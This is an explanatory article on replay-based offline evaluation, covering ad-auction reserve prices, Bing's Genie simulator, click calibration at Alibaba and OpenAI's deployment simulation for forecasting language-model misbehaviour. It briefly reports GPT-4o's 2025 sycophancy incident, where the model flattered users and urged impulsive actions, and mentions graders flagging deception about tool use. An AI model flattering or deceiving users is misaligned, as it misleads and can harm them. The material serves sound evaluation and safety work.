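# Replaying logged traffic to predict what a changed system would do: ad auctions, language models and the limits of offline evaluation

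## Logs, policies and the question a replay answers

Replay is a way to estimate how a changed version of an automated system would have handled traffic that the existing version already served. Search engines, news sites and chatbots log the requests they receive and how they handle each one. An operator considering a change can run the changed version on those logs and count results such as revenue, clicks or harmful replies before any user sees it. Companies that run news pages and ad auctions developed much of the method in the 2010s. In 2026, OpenAI published a study that used replay to forecast how often a new language model would misbehave after release.

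A *policy* is the rule or model that decides what a system does in each case. It can be as simple as a minimum price for an advertising slot or as complex as a language model that writes replies. The *logging policy* is the one that was running when the operator recorded the traffic. The *candidate policy* is the changed one, whose effects the operator wants to predict.

The *log* is the record itself, and its omissions matter as much as its contents. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) describes the log of Yahoo's front page, where a program chose which news story to feature for each visitor. Each entry held some information about the visitor, the story shown, and whether the visitor clicked. About twenty stories were available at any moment, so each entry recorded the visitor's reaction to one story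 but not to the other nineteen or so.

### Why operators want a forecast before a live test

The usual way to find out whether a change is an improvement is an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns users or requests to the old policy or the new one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck normally comes from the policy. *Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018), a paper about a replay system at Microsoft's Bing Ads, calls A/B testing the most reliable method available, but much of its introduction explains why the team often could not use it.

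An A/B test needs a working version of the change, built to the standard of the live system, even if the idea turns out to be worthless. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a couple of months as the typical duration of a test on Bing's ad system. Traffic is also limited. Engineers can overlap several experiments on the same users, but every test still needs enough visitors to tell a real effect from noise. Genie, by contrast, ran more than 10,000 jobs a year, and live tests of two months each probably could not have covered that many. Live results are also hard to compare with one another, because click rates drift from week to week regardless of the policy.

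A test can also harm the people in it, because they get the candidate policy with whatever faults it has. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where the faults were serious. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update did well on offline evaluations, meaning fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it and completed the rollout on April 25. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later.

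The A/B test in that case exposed users to the fault but failed to reveal it, because it tracked measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, which an overly agreeable model can do well on. A replay would not automatically have done better, since OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process at the time, and developers can forecast how often a behavior occurs only if they look for it. Replay does let them check a new model's responses in many ordinary conversations before any user sees them.

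### The question in the past tense

An operator wants to know how the system will perform after a change. Bottou and colleagues instead ask how the system would have performed if the new policy had been in place while the data was being collected. They call this a counterfactual question because it concerns a situation that did not occur. The question can also stipulate other conditions. For example, they stipulate that users and advertisers do not react to the change, which is impossible in practice but makes the question much easier to answer from the log. Using the answer to predict next month's performance requires a further assumption that next month's traffic will resemble the logged traffic.

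Looking for the answer directly in the log, without a replay, can mislead, as Bottou and colleagues show with an example from Bing. They took search pages with at least two ads in the prominent position above the results, and compared 2,000 pages where the system had given the top ad a low chance of a click with 2,000 where it had given a high one. Users clicked on the second ad 6.2% of the time in the first group and 7.5% in the second, which suggests that a strong top ad helps the ad beneath it. But the pattern reversed when the researchers split the pages by the system's estimate for the second ad. Among pages with a low estimate, the rates were 5.1% under a weak top ad and 4.8% under a strong one. Among pages with a high estimate, they were 18.1% and 15.6%.

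This probably happened because people who are searching for something to buy click more on every ad, and the system's estimates are also higher for those searches. The raw comparison mostly reflected the difference between shoppers and everyone else. Another hidden difference might reverse the result again, and the operator could not tell from the log. Replay avoids this particular problem because it runs the same searches through both policies, so the mix of searches cannot differ. But it works only to the extent that the operator can determine what would have happened after the new policy's choices.

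### A worked example: raising a reserve price

Ad auctions illustrate replay well because their rules are explicit and the arithmetic is short. When a person opens a web page, advertisers' software may bid for the empty slot on it. *Learning Algorithms for Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2013) describes the format that most exchanges used at the time, the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it then pays, so in a single auction it does best by bidding what the slot is worth to it.

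A keen buyer with no close rival gets the slot very cheaply, so sellers set a *reserve price*, the least they will accept. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher, and if no bid reaches the reserve, the slot stays unsold. If b1 is the highest bid, b2 the second-highest and r the reserve, the seller's revenue is b2 when r is below b2, r when r lies between b2 and b1, and nothing when r is above b1.

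Suppose a log contains three auctions, with bids of 5 and 3 in the first, 4 and 1 in the second, and 2 and 1.5 in the third. The logging policy was a reserve of 0.5, which was too low to affect any price, so the seller earned 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5. The candidate policy is a reserve of 3.5. To replay it, the seller applies the same rule to the same bids. The first winner now pays 3.5 instead of 3, and the second pays 3.5 instead of 1. In the third auction, the top bid of 2 is below the reserve, so the slot goes unsold. Revenue rises 27% to 3.5 + 3.5 + 0 = 7, while the number of slots filled falls from three to two.

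Nothing limits the seller to one candidate. The same three records yield a forecast for any reserve:

| Reserve | Bids 5, 3 | Bids 4, 1 | Bids 2, 1.5 | Revenue | Slots filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (logged) | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 4.01 | 4.01 | 0 | 0 | 4.01 | 1 |

A reserve of 2 brings in as much as a reserve of 3.5 and leaves no slots unsold, so a publisher that wants to avoid empty ad space would prefer it. A reserve of 4 brings in the most, but the seller should be wary of it because it exactly matches the top bid in the second auction, and a reserve of 4.01 would halve revenue. A reserve that fits one log this closely may do badly on the next day's bids. For this reason, Mohri and Muñoz Medina treat choosing a reserve as a problem of learning from many past auctions, and they prove bounds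 on how much performance on the sample can differ from performance on new auctions.

Most of the gain comes from auctions with a wide gap between the two top bids, like the second one here. *Objective Variables for Probabilistic Revenue Maximization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2015) illustrates this with sales on eBay. In one sale, the two highest bids were $43.03 and $17.50, so a reserve could have added up to $25.53. In another, they were $39.83 and $39.17, so a reserve could have added at most 66 cents.

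The calculation needs the top two bids from each auction, but not the reserve the seller used at the time. If the seller had used the reserve of 3.5 and stored only the bids that reached it, the log would contain one auction with a single bid of 5, one with a single bid of 4 and one with no bids. Replaying a reserve of 0.5 on those records would give revenue of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, while the true figure is 5.5.

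Every number in the table also assumes that the bids stay the same. The forecast of 7 is a *static replay value*, the result of applying a new rule to the log while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. The *live launch effect* is what happens when the new policy takes effect and people, budgets and markets respond. For example, if the advertiser who bid 4 lowered its bid to 3.4, revenue under the new reserve would be 3.5, less than the seller earned before the change.

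Auctions on search pages are more complicated than this. Bing sold several positions at once, and advertisers paid only if the user clicked. The system therefore ranked ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated probability of a click. An ad with a bid of 2 and a 5% chance of a click scores 0.10 and ranks above one with a bid of 3 and a 3% chance, which scores 0.09. The winning advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have kept its place, here 1.8 per click. To replay a change in such a system, the operator needs data on clicks as well as bids. If the new policy shows an ad that the old one did not, the operator must estimate whether the user would have clicked, because the log has no record of it.

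### The same operation on a conversation

A chat log allows much the same procedure. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a tax form, gets an answer, and then writes that the answer looks wrong. The operator selects one of the user's messages, say the complaint, and keeps the conversation up to and including it, which is called the *prefix*. The operator then deletes everything after the prefix and has the candidate model write a new reply to the complaint. The old model's first answer stays because it is part of the conversation the candidate model has to respond to.

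Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this *deployment simulation*. They draw user messages at random from recent traffic, so each kind of request appears about as often as it does in real use. A separate language model with fixed instructions then checks each new reply for a given kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies it flags is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour.

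The prefix corresponds to the bids in the auction, and the candidate model corresponds to the new reserve. Replaying a reserve of 3.5 on the three auctions always gives an outcome of 7, but a language model may answer the same message differently on each attempt, and the grader can misjudge whether an answer counts as misbehaviour. The user's next message in the log responded to the old reply, so the operator cannot reuse it after the new one.

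Two sources of error recur in auctions, news pages and conversations. *Simulator fidelity* is how closely the offline system reproduces what the live system would do with the same input. Low fidelity will make the forecast inaccurate even if the log is complete. *Logging bias* is error caused by the logging policy's effect on which cases and outcomes the operator recorded, as with the stories Yahoo never showed a given visitor.

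### Origins

The early work on web services began with news recommendation. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, argued that records of randomly chosen stories were enough to evaluate a new way of choosing them, and tried this on more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. Their 2011 paper added a fuller mathematical treatment and checked the forecasts against live traffic. At Microsoft, Bottou and colleagues set out the counterfactual view of ad placement in 2012, and by 2018 Bing had used Genie for three years as one of its main tools for tuning its ad marketplace. Researchers at OpenAI described an early version of the method for language models in December 2025. The full study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), covers about 1.3 million conversations and cites the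 Bing work as a precedent. According to the study, OpenAI has already used the results in decisions about deployment.

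## When replaying a log gives the right answer

A seller can replay a log of auctions with a new reserve price because it knows the auction's rules and can apply them to any set of bids. Yahoo could not use replay to test a news story that a visitor never saw, because it had no rule for what that visitor would click on. More generally, Bottou and colleagues state that replay is valid if the operator knows every function on every causal path from the point of change to the point of measurement. A *causal path* is a chain of causes and effects. For example, a reserve price affects which ads appear, and the ads affect what people click. A *function* determines an effect from its causes. The operator knows a function if it can compute the effect for any combination of causes, including combinations that never occurred in the log.

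### Eight equations for one search page

Bottou and colleagues apply this to ad placement with a *structural equation model*, a list of equations that each give one effect in terms of its direct causes. The variables u (the user and what they want) and v (the ads and bids that advertisers have submitted) come from outside the model. The equations then give the other variables in order.

| Quantity | Equation | Does the operator know the function? |
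|---|---|---|
| Query | x = f1(u) | No |
| Eligible ads | a = f2(x, v) | Yes |
| Bids | b = f3(x, v) | Yes |
| Scores | q = f4(x, a) | Yes |
| Slate of ads | s = f5(a, q, b) | Yes |
| Price per click | c = f6(a, q, b) | Yes |
| Clicks | y = f7(s, u) | No |
| Revenue | z = f8(y, c) | Yes |

The scores include the estimated click probabilities and the reserve prices, and the slate is the set of winning ads with their positions. Each equation also has a random term, omitted here, for variation that the causes do not explain. The operator knows six of the functions because it designed them, but it does not know the other two, which describe the user.

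One of the two gaps is more harmful than the other. Suppose the operator replaces the model that estimates click probabilities, which changes f4. The query comes before the scores, so the change cannot affect it, and the operator can take it from the log without knowing why someone typed "car insurance". Clicks come after the scores, so f7 lies on the path from the change to any measurement that depends on clicks.

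In the earlier example, the ad with a bid of 2 beat the one with a bid of 3 and paid 1.8 per click. If its estimated 5% chance of a click was right, it earned Bing 0.09 per page on average. Suppose the new model raises the estimate for the other ad from 3% to 4%. That ad's score becomes 0.12, so it takes the slot and pays 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5 per click. Replay gives the new score, winner and price exactly, but revenue also depends on how often users click. Bing earns 0.10 per page if they click on the new winner 4% of the time, but only 0.075 if they click 3% of the time. The change could therefore raise or lower revenue, and the log can't be used to tell which because it contains only the user's reaction to the ad that lost its place.

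Replaying the log gives the right answer on pages where the new scores produce the same slate. Users do not see scores or prices, so in this model their clicks depend only on what they want and on the slate, and the logged clicks still apply. Many search pages have no eligible ads and would earn nothing under any reserve price. Replay can go wrong only on pages where the slate changes, but these are usually the pages the operator cares about.

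### Reweighting needs different knowledge

An operator that does not know how users would respond to a change can sometimes estimate the result from responses they have already given. Suppose a site showed story A to a random half of its visitors and story B to the rest, and 6% clicked on A and 4% on B. If it had shown A to a random three-quarters of them instead, the estimated click rate would be 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 4% = 5.5%. This method, called *reweighting*, does not require a theory of why people click, because random assignment gave each story a similar audience.

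For reweighting, the operator needs to know only how likely the old and new policies were to make each logged choice, because the parts of the system that stayed the same cancel out. For replay, the operator needs to know every function between the change and the measurement, but not how the old policy made its decisions.

Reweighting also requires a log with randomness in it. The old policy must have had some chance of making each choice that the new one would make, and a system that always shows the ad with the highest score gives most alternatives no chance. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, adds the requirement that no unrecorded step alter the choice before the user responds. In large ad systems, caching and audience targeting often make such unrecorded changes.

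Such steps also cause problems for replay. Malmir and colleagues consider auction replay powerful when the auction's logic and everything downstream of it are fully specified and stable. Even if a company wrote every function in its ad system, the team running the replay may not have working versions of all of them.

### Inputs that the change itself would alter

Replay feeds old inputs to a new policy, which makes sense only if the new policy would have received the same inputs. This is roughly true in stock control. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, evaluated rules for how many units of each product a retailer should order. They treated customer demand, delivery times, purchase costs and selling prices as inputs that the ordering rule does not influence. Selling prices fit this assumption because the retailer matched its competitors' prices. With these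 inputs fixed, they could run any ordering rule on the same history and calculate the resulting stock by adding deliveries and subtracting sales.

The history was missing some of the demand. If 14 customers want a product and the warehouse holds 10, the log shows 10 sales. Replaying that log with a rule that would have stocked 15 gives 10 sales again, when the right answer is 14. We know how to calculate sales from stock and demand, but the log doesn't show the full demand because the old rule ordered too little stock. Madeka and colleagues estimated the lost demand from the number of people who viewed the product's page while it was out of stock.

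Functions that look simple can also be only approximately right. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) checked a simulator of this kind against two real deployments of ordering policies. They gave it the actual demand and delivery times and restarted it each week from the actual state of the warehouse, so the remaining error came mainly from the simulator's mechanics. Its figures for the total volume of arriving goods were off by an average of 13.2% in one deployment and 11.8% in the other.

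The error also depended on which quantity was being predicted. In the first deployment, the researchers fitted a line relating real to simulated values for each product and week, where a slope of 1 means the two agree in scale. The slope was almost exactly 1 for sales and about 0.9 for stock levels, but only 0.67 for arriving goods. An operator could reasonably trust this simulator's predictions for sales but not for deliveries.

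In video streaming, download speed is treated as an input but can be affected by the player's own choices. A video player downloads a film in short chunks and chooses the picture quality of each one. To test a new rule for choosing quality, engineers commonly replay the download speeds from past sessions. This assumes that the change under test would not have altered the recorded data, which *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls the *exogenous trace assumption*. But a connection takes time to reach its full speed, so a player that requests small, low-quality chunks may record a lower speed than one that requests large chunks on the same line.

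The researchers had data from Puffer, an experimental streaming service that assigns viewers to quality rules at random. Random assignment should give each rule a similar mix of connections, yet the recorded speeds differed between rules. The team tuned one rule and compared it with a rival called BBA. A conventional replay simulator predicted that the tuned rule would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, but when deployed on Puffer it stalled only 0.7 times as much. The simulated direction was wrong because the simulator left out part of the causal path, the function that turns a line's capacity and the size of the chunk into a download speed.

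### The isolation assumption

The eight equations treat the user's intent and the advertisers' bids as given, but Bing's pages influence both. After seeing a page of irrelevant ads, a user may start ignoring ads or searching elsewhere, and an advertiser whose ads bring in few sales may lower its bid. Bottou and colleagues represent this by linking copies of the model, so that the slate and clicks on one page affect what the user wants on the next. With enough links, every page that Bing ever served becomes part of one model, and the whole log is a single observation of it, from which no one can estimate an average.

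They therefore make an *isolation assumption* that the outcome on one page does not affect any other page. Formally, each page's u and v are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. The name comes from thermodynamics, where an isolated system exchanges no energy or matter with its surroundings.

This assumption lets the operator treat f3 as a known function, since f3 only looks up the bids that advertisers have submitted. The hard part, how an advertiser decides what to bid, belongs to v, and under isolation v does not respond to the change.

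According to the paper, the assumption holds only up to a point. Users and advertisers both watch their budgets towards the end of the month, so their behaviour is related across pages. Each page also contributes a little to satisfaction, and the effects add up until they become measurable after a few weeks. An operator can fairly easily model all the pages a user sees in a half-hour session as one unit, but the paper describes doing this for several weeks of auctions as practically impossible.

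An operator that looks only at replayed revenue may adopt changes that bring in money now but drive users and advertisers away later. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking stand-ins for user and advertiser satisfaction, such as the relevance of the ads, as rated by human judges, and the advertisers' surplus, which is the value they get from clicks beyond what they pay. In one tuning exercise, they maximized the estimated value of the ads to advertisers instead of Bing's revenue, with a limit on the average number of ads in the prominent positions. Bing could not raise that value just by charging more for the same clicks. A fall in one of these measures is a reason to doubt the revenue forecast, but it does not measure how much revenue the change will eventually cost.

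### Replay value, off-policy value and launch effect

Using reserve prices as their example, Shekhar and Howard distinguish three quantities in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026). The static replay value holds bids fixed. The *off-policy value* can be estimated from a log if the old policy chose at random with known probabilities and sometimes made the choices the new policy would make. The live launch effect includes new bidding strategies, shifted budgets and knock-on effects between auctions. They warn that these quantities are "not interchangeable" and regard confusing either offline value with the live effect as the main risk of the method.

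An off-policy value can account for an unknown function such as f7 because it uses real people's clicks, but it does not necessarily account for the market's reaction. If an exchange tries a higher reserve on a random 1% of its auctions, bidders may barely notice and keep bidding as before. The resulting log is good evidence about single auctions but poor evidence about a market where every auction has the higher reserve.

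In *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) write the value of a live policy as V = R + Γ, where R is the replay value and Γ is the effect of the market's response. The log gives an estimate of R but usually contains little information about Γ. An operator choosing between two policies doesn't need the full value of Γ, because a response that changes both policies' values equally leaves their order the same. In the three-auction example, a reserve of 4 brought in 8 and a reserve of 2 brought in 7. If the response cost the seller 1 in both cases, the higher reserve would still lead, 7 to 6. If it cost 2.5 under the higher reserve and 0.5 under the lower one, the lower reserve would lead, 6.5 to 5.5. Shekhar and Howard prove that the replay ranking holds when the lead in replay exceeds the statistical error plus the largest plausible difference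 between the two responses.

### Five cases

The simplest case is an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to each photo. To estimate a new classifier's error rate, a developer runs it on photos with known correct labels and counts the mistakes. The developer can compute both the classifier's guess and its comparison with the correct label, so there is no unknown function, and ordinary testing on labelled data is a valid replay. The photos still have to resemble those the classifier will be used on. The labels must also be independent of the old classifier, which they might not be if they came from users who accepted its suggestions.

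Replaying the log also gives the right price under a new reserve, as long as the bids stay the same. Shekhar and Howard apply the reserve rule from the three-auction example to each auction that ended in a sale. They replay only increases, because a lower reserve might have sold some of the unsold slots, and the log has no payment for those. What buyers will pay after a launch also depends on how advertisers set their bids, and that function is unknown.

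For clicks on an ad that the old system never showed, the unknown function is f7, the user's response to the slate. Reweighting cannot help if the ad had no chance of appearing. The remaining option is a *response model*, which learns from logged clicks to predict the missing ones. Its weakness, as Malmir and colleagues point out, is that it learns from ads the old policy chose, but the operator applies it to ads the new policy would choose, which may be quite different.

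Estimated click probabilities are uncertain, so Bottou and colleagues wanted to tune a setting that makes the auction rely less on them. They used randomized logs to do this. A response model would have been a particularly poor choice, because simulating users with a click model would have meant trusting the kind of estimates that the setting was meant to guard against.

An operator can run a language model on logged conversations even though no one can write down how the model produces its replies. Williams and colleagues run the candidate model on each prefix and grade the reply. Predicting how often the grader will flag a reply involves no unknown function, as long as the reply depends only on the conversation. Predicting how often replies really break the content rule does involve one, the correct judgement of each reply, which the grader only approximates. The researchers say that their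 graders may be imperfect, but they use the same ones before and after release, so they can check a forecast of the flagged rate even when some of the flags are mistaken. Replies that rely on a web search or another tool add another unknown function, because the operator may not know what the tool would have returned.

Replaying a log can't reliably predict whether a user will come back next week, for either ads or chatbots. The operator doesn't know how a page or reply changes the user's opinion of the service, or how that opinion affects the later decision to open it again. In the ad model, the outcome also depends on f1, the function that turns a user's intent into a query. The operator could ignore f1 when measuring a single page, but here it partly determines the outcome. Reweighting a log of individually randomized pages would not solve the problem either, because a user's opinion forms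 over many pages. The operator would have to run an A/B test that gives some users the new policy for weeks.

Whether a replay gives the right answer therefore depends on what is being measured as well as on the log. An operator that raises its reserve price can use a log of search pages to compute how many ads would have appeared and what each click would have cost, but not how many clicks there would have been. OpenAI can use a log of conversations to estimate how often a new model's next reply would be flagged, but not how many of the people in those conversations would have stopped using ChatGPT.

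## Rerunning recorded ad auctions

To forecast the effect of a change, Genie, the replay system at Bing Ads, reruns the logged auctions with Bing's own code to get the new ads and prices. It then uses a response model to predict how users would have clicked on the new pages. Bayir and colleagues keep the logged queries and bids fixed, so a Genie forecast is a static replay value with modelled clicks.

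### One job from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at Bing wants to know what a higher reserve price would do. Genie first rebuilds the information the ad server had when it handled each search. The ads, auction settings and page layouts come from several logs, so Genie joins them, converts them into the format the live auction software reads, and checks the result.

It then trains the click model on ads that Bing really showed, each marked as clicked or not clicked. The model's inputs include the height of the ad on the page and a score for how likely people are to click on it regardless of its position. Most jobs use a method called Bayesian probit. It divides each input into ranges and gives every range a weight, which has a mean (the best estimate) and a variance (the uncertainty). For a given ad, the model adds up the means to get μ and the variances to get σ², and predicts a click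 with probability

Φ(μ / √(σ² + β²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply the probability rises as that number increases. Genie can also use boosted decision trees, which were slightly more accurate but didn't run on the data system that handles the rest of the job.

The auctions take up 50% to 85% of the computation. For each search, Genie changes the reserve price in the rebuilt inputs and calls the same software library that runs the live auction. The library ranks the ads, sets the prices and chooses a layout, so a higher reserve can change how many ads appear and where, as well as what they cost. Genie then applies the click model to the resulting page, records the expected clicks and revenue, and restores the original inputs before trying the next reserve price. In the paper's speed tests, a job tried up to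 1,000 settings on each search, and the largest runs used 10,000 processing nodes.

Finally, Genie adds up the results over all searches and compares each setting with the unchanged system.

Three values for each of 15 parameters give more than 14 million combinations, too many to simulate them all, and some Bing jobs tune more than 15 to 20 parameters. For those jobs, Genie simulates a sample of combinations, fits a regression that predicts the metrics from the parameters, and uses the regression to find promising settings to simulate next.

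Genie treats each search separately, so it can easily spread the work over many machines or use only a sample of the log. Treating searches separately can fail when auctions depend on one another through campaign budgets. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (2025) found that sampling auctions before replaying them in order could give very poor estimates.

Rerunning the code is especially useful when many teams change the system at once. Suppose one team has been collecting data since Monday to tune its part of the auction, and on Thursday another team changes an earlier part that feeds into it. With a method that relies on logged outcomes, the first team would have to discard the data from before Thursday. Genie can rerun Monday's searches with Thursday's code. It can also try changes that Microsoft cannot easily make in live traffic, such as altering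 advertisers' bids.

### Forecasts beside live results

Bayir and colleagues first checked Genie's components on samples of desktop, mobile and tablet traffic from January 2018. Genie converted more than 99% of logged requests into usable inputs and replayed more than 99% of those correctly, so at least 98% of all requests passed both steps.

The remaining 2% of requests could still matter if they were unusual. If a change would raise revenue by 10 percentage points more on those requests than on the others, leaving them out would make the forecast about 0.2 points too low. This error is noticeable because Bing's engineers make decisions about changes of 1% or 2%.

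The team also compared the total number of clicks the model predicted with the number that occurred. The difference was under 1% on a week of desktop traffic. Errors can cancel out in this measure, so a model that predicted 100 clicks too many for one group of ads and 100 too few for another would get a perfect score.

The more informative tests compared whole forecasts with A/B test results. Over five periods in April and May 2018, the team repeatedly tuned the parameters of an existing model, deployed the best setting on part of the desktop traffic and measured the change against a control group. They forecast each change with Genie and with importance sampling, which reweights logs recorded with randomized parameters. The table gives the average gap between the forecast and measured changes, in percentage points.

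| Metric | Importance sampling, earlier logs | Genie, earlier logs | Importance sampling, logs from the test dates | Genie, logs from the test dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per thousand pages | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Ads above the results, per page | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Clicks per page | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Cost per click | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Genie did best on cost per click and the number of ads, which depend heavily on code it can run. The two methods were close on revenue and clicks, which depend more on users.

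The comparison on earlier logs probably favours Genie a little. The engineers deployed the settings that ranked best under importance sampling. Those settings ranked best partly because their forecasts were high, so the forecasts were likely to be too optimistic. Genie was used only to forecast the effect of settings already chosen. On logs from the test dates, where both methods estimated the effect afresh, Genie's lead on revenue shrank to 0.02 points and importance sampling was slightly better on clicks. With only five periods and no margins of error, we can't tell from differences this small which method is better.

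A separate trial involved a new policy, for which Bing had no randomized logs. Several teams had built new models, and an engineer ran more than six Genie jobs to tune their parameters together. The team A/B tested the chosen setting from 31 January to 2 February, then used Genie to apply the same setting to the control group's traffic from those three days.

| Source | Dates of the traffic | Revenue per thousand pages | Clicks per page | Ads above the results, per page |
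|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 31 January to 2 February | +1.60% | +0.14% | +4.74% |
| Genie | 31 January to 2 February | +1.73% | +0.07% | +5.13% |
| Genie | 24 to 30 January | +1.81% | +0.04% | +5.33% |

Every forecast had the right sign. The revenue forecast was off by only 0.13 points when it used logs from the test dates, but an operator deciding whether to run the test would not have had those logs. The forecast from the previous week's logs, which would have been available, was off by 0.21 points. The older logs gave less accurate forecasts on all three metrics, which Bayir and colleagues attribute to changes in user and advertiser behaviour.

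Running the same setting on both sets of logs helps separate the causes of the error. About 0.13 points of the revenue error remained when the dates matched, so that part came from the simulator or from noise in the live test. Using older traffic added another 0.08 points.

This was a single trial, and its error was much smaller than the 1.16-point average in the five tuning periods. If that average is typical, a forecast gain of 1% could easily turn out to be a loss. Genie would still be useful for discarding bad settings and finding ones worth a live test.

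### Reproducing the old pages

Before trusting a simulator, an engineer usually runs it with the old settings and checks that it produces the pages in the log. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the inputs or the code, and there is little reason to believe its output for other settings. However, passing this check does not validate a forecast for a new policy. A program that copied each page from the log, whatever the settings, would pass, but it would predict that no change has any effect.

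Genie runs the auction, so its 99% accuracy is good evidence that the rebuilt inputs are right. It is weaker evidence that code activated only by the new settings will run correctly, and it doesn't test predictions of clicks on ads that Bing did not show, because reproducing the old pages doesn't involve those clicks.

A log may also contain enough to rerun the old auction correctly but lack ads that the new one needs, such as those with bids below the old reserve price. Uber's *Accelerating Advertising Optimization* (2023) describes a simulator for Uber Eats that addresses this by logging every candidate ad that enters an auction, including those that later stages filter out, with their bids and predicted response rates. The log still lacks ads that the system removes at the earlier retrieval stage, so Uber cannot yet use the simulator to test some targeting changes.

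A better check is to compare forecasts with live tests of changes already made. Uber did this for a new reserve price design and for larger campaign budgets in different regions, and reports that the simulated and live results agreed closely. But it gives no error figures, so we can't tell whether its simulator is more accurate than Genie.

### How a small click error reverses a forecast

Suppose an operator replays 100,000 pages with one ad on each. Under the old policy, users click on 4% of the ads and each click earns $1, so revenue is $4,000. The new policy puts a different ad on 40,000 of the pages. The new ads earn $1.30 per click, but users click on only 3% of them. The click model predicts the old ads' click rate exactly but overestimates the new ads' rate by 5%, at 3.15%.

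| Pages | Old policy | New policy, true revenue | New policy, forecast revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 with the same ad | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 40,000 with a new ad | $1,600 | $1,560 | $1,638 |
| Total | $4,000 | $3,960 | $4,038 |
| Change | | −1.0% | +0.95% |

The new policy loses 1% of revenue, but the replay forecasts a gain of almost the same size. An error of 2.6% on the new ads would have been enough to hide the loss. Testing the click model on the log would not reveal the problem because the log contains only the old ads, on which the model makes no errors.

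If the model had been 5% too high on every ad, the simulations would still have shown the correct 1% fall in revenue, from $4,200 under the old policy to $4,158 under the new one. This is a good reason to simulate both policies and compare the two simulations, as Genie does. The comparison removes errors that affect both policies equally, but not errors concentrated on newly promoted ads.

Errors are likely to be concentrated there, because an auction that ranks ads partly by predicted click rate tends to select ads whose rates the model overestimates (Bai, Xie and Wang, 2018, *Practical Constrained Optimization of Auction Mechanisms in E-Commerce Sponsored Search Advertising*). If two ads are equally good and the model overrates one, that one wins.

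Bayesian probit can add to this when the model is unsure. With μ = −1.75, β = 1 and no uncertainty (σ² = 0), the predicted click probability is 4%. If σ² rises to 0.21 and μ stays the same, the probability rises to 5.6%, because uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50%. Averaging over uncertainty is sound in principle, but if the model's starting assumptions are poor, it may inflate predictions for unfamiliar kinds of ad. Bayir and colleagues warn that Genie has difficulty with settings far from those in live use, because such settings change the click model's inputs too much.

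### Correcting the click rates at Alibaba

Bai and colleagues built a replay system for the ads in mobile search on Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's shopping sites. Their logs recorded every candidate ad in each auction, along with its bid and its predicted click and purchase rates. This came to hundreds of terabytes a day. They reused the live system's click predictions instead of training a new model, but those predictions were too high on average.

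They corrected the predictions by *calibration*, which means adjusting them to match the click rates that users actually produced. For each position on the page, they sorted past ads into groups by predicted click rate and computed the real rate in each group. They then looked for corrected rates as close as possible to the real ones, with the restriction that a higher prediction could never get a lower corrected rate. Formally, they minimized

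Σ n(ω − r)²

where n is the number of ads shown in a group, r is their real click rate and ω is the corrected rate, which must not fall from one group to the next.

Suppose three groups of equal size have predicted rates of 2%, 4% and 6% and real rates of 1.8%, 3.9% and 3.5%. The real rate drops from the second group to the third, which the restriction does not allow, so both groups get their average of 3.7%. The replay then uses 3.7% for an ad with a predicted rate of 6%.

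To test calibration, the team used replay with and without it to search for auction settings predicted to raise the click rate by at least 2.5%, then deployed the results on 1% of live traffic. The settings found with calibration raised the click rate by 2.31%, compared with only 0.89% for those found without it. Calibration made the forecast much more accurate in this case, but it has the same weakness as the click model because its corrections come from ads that the old ranking selected.

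Correcting each position separately matters because people look less at ads further down the page. *Optimal Delivery with Budget Constraint in E-Commerce Advertising* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models this *position bias* in another Alibaba replay system. It estimates the chance of a click by multiplying the chance that a user looks at the position by the click rate of the ad itself. Suppose everyone looks at the top position and 40% look at the fourth. An ad with a click rate of 5% at the top would then get 2% in fourth place. A replay that moved the ad down but kept the 5% rate would predict two and a half times as many clicks as it would get.

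Wei and colleagues compared simulated clicks with live ones and found a much smaller gap when they took position into account. They also found an error in the price of a click. Their auction used the same pricing rule as Bing's, under which the winner in the earlier example bid 2 but paid 1.8, so using the bid as the price would overstate that cost by 11%. When they calculated the real price from the auction rules, the gap between simulated and live costs also shrank.

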